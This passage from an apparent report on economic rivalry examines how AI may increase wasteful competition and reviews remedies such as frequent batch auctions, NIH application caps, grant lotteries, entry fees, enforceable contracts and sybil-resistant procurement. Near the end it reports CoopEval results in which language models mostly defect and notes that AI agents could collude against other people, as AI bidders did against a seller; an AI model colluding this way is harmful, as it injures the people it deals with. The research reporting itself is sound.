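### The missing measurement

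No published study appears to measure what share of AI use goes to rivalry. *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of how generative AI changes the incentive to seek rents, and Acemoglu's calculation covers only a few industries. Turner, in *We're living in the age of the zero-sum economy* (2018), mentions the anthropologist David Graeber's claim that as much as 30 percent of all work is in pointless jobs. That figure can't be used to estimate the share of work that goes to rivalry, because a job can be pointless without being competitive, and competitive work such as a good trial lawyer's can be valuable to the client.

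Records of what people ask AI systems to do would not be enough either. A request to improve a letter looks the same whether the letter gives an employer useful information or only helps one applicant displace another. The two cases differ in whether the benefit remains when everyone does the same.

Experiments that give AI to some people and not to others can miss this difference. If an applicant with AI gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an applicant without it, the experiment records a benefit, though the number of jobs has not changed. A better test would give AI to everyone in some towns or industries and to nobody in others, and then compare the totals. If people gain much more on average from AI when their rivals lack it than when everyone in their town has it, much of the individual gain came at other people's expense.

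## Rules that reduce waste

The organiser of a contest can often make it less wasteful without knowing how much rivalry costs the economy. An exchange can stop rewarding tiny differences in speed, and a research funder can limit applications or award grants by lottery. In this section, capability means being able to compete with less effort or at greater speed. Either can make a rule fail if it worked only because entries were slow and hard to produce.

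### Making speed worth less

Budish, Cramton and Shim, who measured the trading race between Chicago and New York, proposed ending it with frequent batch auctions. The exchange divides the day into short, equal intervals. It collects every order that arrives during an interval and then matches them all at a single price, regardless of which came first.

Suppose again that a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when their value jumps to $100.10. It can cancel at any time before the interval ends, so it doesn't have to react faster than its rivals. If it misses the deadline, the nine rivals who want the shares have to outbid each other, because being first doesn't help. Their bids push the price to about $100.10, and the market maker loses almost nothing. The auction removes most of the $90 prize as well as most of the reward for speed.

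Speed still helps when news comes just before an interval ends, because only the fastest firms can react in time. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for this advantage. If a trader is slower than its rival by d and the interval has length L, both orders reach the same auction with probability (L − d)/L. If the exchange then picks the winner at random, the slower trader wins with probability

½ · (L − d)/L.

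A trader who is 1 millisecond slower wins 25 percent of the time if the interval is 2 milliseconds, and 49 percent if it is 50 milliseconds. *Libra* objects that such delays are long compared with the gaps they offset. But the most common winning margin in London was only 5 to 10 microseconds. With an interval of 1 millisecond, a firm that gets 10 microseconds ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 50.5 percent. That gain is worth 45 cents on a $90 prize, compared with $45 when the first message always wins.

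The drawback is that everyone has to wait, including traders who were not racing. A speed bump, which delays messages on their way into the exchange, has a similar drawback. It also has to delay some messages more than others, since an equal delay would leave the order of arrival unchanged. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes one version that slows fast connections to match the slowest.

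Few markets have tried these rules. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions. The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump of 350 microseconds, and Turquoise, a platform of the London Stock Exchange, runs auctions at random times every few seconds. These examples show that such markets can operate, but not how much a general switch would save, because firms that trade there still need speed to trade elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the 17 percent fall in trading costs by calculation, not from a trial. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), exchanges also have a reason to resist the change, since they make money by selling speed.

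### Limiting the number of entries

A cap on effort stops agents from putting in more effort when it becomes easier. If the two consulting firms could spend at most 10 each on their proposals, total spending would fall from 50 to 20 and each would still have an even chance of winning. A cap of 30 would change nothing, because neither firm wants to spend more than 25.

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. NIH (2025) explained that large batches of applications could unfairly strain its review process. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

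The cap works more like the limit of 30 than the limit of 10. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If those applicants averaged eight each and everyone else averaged 1.5, the cap would remove less than 2 percent of all applications. Its main benefit is to keep batches of 40 applications from becoming common.

Total applications have kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 in the round for May 2026 and more than 35,000 in the round for January 2027, counted before the small-business deadlines. To cope, most review panels will discuss 30 to 35 percent of applications instead of about half.

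These figures do not show that the cap failed, since there might have been even more applications without it. NIH also made fewer awards in fiscal 2025 and again in fiscal 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges. Researchers who fail to get a grant have good reason to apply again.

Caps also give people a reason to enter under other names. A laboratory with four senior researchers can submit 24 applications to NIH if they take turns as lead. Online, the other names need not belong to real people. If a job site allows six applications per account and a new account costs 0.1, an agent can send 60 applications by spending 1 on accounts.

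Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make such false identities harder to detect. Requiring people to log in only partly solves the problem, because if a site closes someone's account, they can open another. Proof of personhood is a stronger check. The World Foundation's system, for example, identifies people by their irises. But a site can rely on such a system only if most of its users have enrolled.

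A cap on spending can even increase waste when rivals are unequal, because it stops the stronger one from outbidding the weaker. In the all-pay auction between bidders who value the prize at 400 and 100, expected spending is 62.5. With a cap of 45, both bid 45, since a 50% chance of winning is worth at least 50 to each, and total spending rises to 90.

Other handicaps have the same effect. In the lottery contest between agents with unit costs of 1 and 4, total spending is 32. If the judge counts only a quarter of the stronger agent's effort, spending rises to 50 and that agent wins only half the time. The exclusion principle works the same way, because weaker agents try harder once they have a better chance.

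### Drawing lots among good candidates

A partial lottery reduces the effect of effort on who wins. Reviewers decide which candidates are good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from among them. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) compares partial lotteries with ordinary grant competitions, in which the funder supports the highest-ranked proposals.

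In their model, proposals are costly signals, like the job applicants' cover letters. If reviewers rank them perfectly, a funded proposal has to be strong enough to deter researchers with worse projects from matching it. Let v be the value of a funded researcher's project, v* the value of the least valuable project that gets funded, and v₀ the private benefit of winning a grant, such as a promotion. In the paper's main example, the researcher's wasted effort is

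(v₀ + v*) · v*/v.

With no private benefit, the effort wasted on the least valuable funded project therefore equals the project's value. The table shows the formula's results for projects worth between 25 and 100, where low values are the most common.

| Per funded project | Average value | Average waste | Net gain | Net gain if v₀ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 | 9 |
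| Fund the best 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 | −4 |
| Fund 15%, by lot from the best 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 | 9 |

Funding only the best 15 percent leads to better projects, but the improvement is worth less than the extra effort. With the lottery, a researcher who qualifies has only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so they put in a third as much effort. The gain per grant depends only on how many researchers qualify.

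The inputs are illustrative, and real reviewers make mistakes. Gross and Bergstrom find that these mistakes reduce waste when grants are scarce, because they reduce how much polishing a good proposal improves its chance of success. The lottery should therefore save less than the table suggests.

Two attempts to make applying for grants easier support the idea that the contest itself drives the effort. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, but researchers spent more time on them. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, but this did not meaningfully reduce the total workload. Neither was a controlled experiment, but both fit the result that making it easier to compete need not, by itself, reduce the total effort competitors make.

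Later trials suggest a lottery need not lower the quality of research much. From 2013 to 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose some eligible projects and drew others by lot. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports no difference between the two groups in publications or patent applications. These are rough measures of quality, and the comparison does not show whether applicants saved any time.

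Another German foundation held the lottery before review in its 2024 funding round for new ideas in university teaching (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). Applicants submitted 6,033 short expressions of interest. The foundation drew 500, received 461 full proposals from those applicants and funded 152. The process cost an estimated €4.2 million in working time, or 8.4 percent of the €50 million available. An ordinary competition would have cost an estimated €13.1 million, or 26.3 percent.

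The second figure comes from a simulation that relies on applicants' own reports of their working hours and whether they would have applied without a lottery. It also leaves out the value of good ideas that nobody reviewed because they lost the draw.

The lottery also did not eliminate wasted effort. On average, an expression of interest took an applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal took 72. By these averages, about two-thirds of applicants' time went into expressions of interest, even though every eligible one had the same chance in the draw. If AI reduces those 11 hours to a few minutes, one person could submit dozens. The draw would then become a lottery contest, in which the chance of winning depends on how many tickets a person holds.

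Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, thinks there is enough evidence for lotteries after review to justify using them more widely. Kolarz also recommends having applicants review one another's proposals. This discourages people from resubmitting old proposals everywhere, and the reviewing they do is useful. But Kolarz doubts that such changes will be enough while researchers' jobs depend on winning grants. In the model, a private benefit of 25 cut the lottery's net gain from 28 to 9, which supports this view.

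A lottery is a bad choice when effort is valuable in itself. In the earlier example, two laboratories each spent 25 on a race for a patent worth 100. If the loser's findings were worth 60 to others, the race would leave a surplus of 110, whereas drawing lots would leave 100. Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding completed research instead of proposals, which would make competing more useful but would favour researchers who are already successful.

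### Charging money in place of effort

Charging contestants a fee can reduce waste because someone else receives the money they spend. Suppose that instead of asking the two consulting firms for proposals, the client charges each a fee of 25 and tosses a coin to award the contract worth 100. Each firm still pays 25 for an even chance, so it expects to gain 25, as before. But the client now receives the 50 that the firms used to spend on proposals, so the surplus rises from 50 to 100.

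The fee shuts out firms that cannot pay in advance. If one firm could create 140 from the contract but has no cash, the other gets it and creates only 100. That is still better than the lottery contest, in which the two firms would create 123 on average but spend about 58 competing, for a surplus of 65. The fee does worse than the contest when the excluded firm would create much more value than the other.

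Fees can also limit volume. In the earlier example, 100 people applied for a job worth 100. Each application cost 1 to make, and the employer spent 50 on reading them. With a fee of 4 per application, only 20 people would apply. They would spend 20 on making their applications and 80 on fees, and the employer would spend 10 on reading. The waste, which doesn't include the fees, would fall from 150 to 30.

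But even the most suitable job seeker may be unable to pay the fee if they have no savings. The employer could also advertise fake jobs to collect 80 in fees each time.

The computer science conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 designed its fee to avoid both problems. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), authors pay $100 per paper, but a paper is free if none of its authors appears on another submission. The money supports reviewers, partly through discounts on registration. Large groups could avoid some fees by listing different authors on each paper, but some contributors would then lose credit for their work. IJCAI promised to evaluate the policy but has not reported whether it reduced submissions.

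Websites have begun to charge AI agents too. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets sites charge automated visitors for each page they collect. The researchers also expect some social media platforms to charge for posts.

### Letting agents bind themselves

Rivals could also save money by agreeing to compete less, but each then has a reason to break the agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to help language models keep such agreements, using four games that included the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of that game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

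The researchers told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
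| Reputation | New partners each round, who can see an agent's past choices | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A program that acts for every agent that delegates to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. In *CoopEval*, recent models nearly always defected when there was no mechanism to encourage cooperation, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Better reasoning is therefore unlikely to produce restraint by itself, but capable models cooperate when the rules make cooperation advantageous.

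A contract could limit the consulting firms' spending. If both agree to spend 10, a firm that breaks the agreement can raise its expected gain from 40 to about 47. If it had to pay the other firm 7 for spending more than 10, it would no longer gain by breaking the agreement, and total spending would fall from 50 to 20.

Such a contract requires a way to verify spending, and firms can easily hide what they spend. The restraint also attracts newcomers. A third firm outside the contract could expect to gain about 31 against two rivals that spend 10 each, compared with about 9 if they spent 25 each. A common rule on the speed of AI development would face both problems.

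The agents in *CoopEval* had an easier task, because they chose from a few visible actions and no new rivals could enter. Even so, contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could also use these mechanisms to collude against other people, as the AI bidders did against the seller.

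### Sharing work without rewarding false identities

Some buyers pay more to keep several suppliers. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) studies blockchain networks that pay outsiders for computing work. Giving all the work to the cheapest provider costs least at first, but the other providers may leave. The network then depends on a single provider, which can raise its price or fail.

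An alternative is to give larger shares to cheaper providers, but this can let a provider increase its share by bidding under several names. Suppose a provider that asks half the price gets twice the share. Two providers that ask 10 and 20 then get 67 and 33 percent. If the more expensive provider bids under ten names, asking 20 each time, its combined share rises to 83 percent.

Garimidi and colleagues prevent this with a version of the lottery contest. The network offers a budget, and each provider pays to compete for it. A provider's share of both the work and the budget equals its share of all the payments. A provider that would pay 20 gains nothing by making ten payments of 2 under different names, because the total is the same.

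This protection gives some work to the more expensive provider. Suppose the budget is 100 and doing all the work would cost one provider 10 and the other 20. In equilibrium, the cheaper provider pays about 22 and the other about 20, so they get 53 and 47 percent of the work. The work then costs 14.7 instead of 10. A budget of 30 would lower this to 13.3, but the cheaper provider would do two-thirds of the work. The network can therefore set the budget according to how much extra cost it will accept for a more even split.

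Providers can also lose money if they misjudge their rivals. If the first provider unexpectedly paid 200, the second would get only 9 percent of the work and lose about 13. This risk could discourage less sophisticated providers and leave the network with fewer of them.

The providers' payments go to the network, so they are a transfer. Bitcoin miners cannot gain from false identities either, but they compete by using up electricity and chips, which are real costs. Two contests with the same rule for dividing the prize can therefore waste very different amounts.

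### What to know before choosing a rule

The best rule depends mainly on whether anyone benefits from the losers' effort. To judge this, an organiser can ask whether it would pay for the losing entries if it had already chosen a winner. A lottery or a fee can save most of what competitors spend on losing entries that are useless. If the entries are useful, the organiser should compare their value with that spending before discouraging it.

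It also matters how much the candidates differ and whether reviewers can tell. A draw loses little if the qualified candidates are about equally good. If one is worth far more than the others, picking that candidate can justify a contest that takes a lot of effort. Handicaps are risky in that case, because they can increase effort and also lead to a worse winner. When rivals compete on price, the extra competition from handicaps may be worth having. Garimidi and colleagues cite research that found government purchases would cost significantly more without contracts reserved for small firms.

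Caps and equal draws require the organiser to know who is entering. If the organiser can't check identities, charging for every entry is safer, but the organiser then needs to know who can't afford the charge and who will receive the money. A hardship waiver would help poorer applicants but would also require an identity check.

Finally, the organiser needs to know what the contestants can do outside its rules. Trading firms will keep buying speed if only one exchange adopts batch auctions, and researchers who reach one funder's limit may apply to another.
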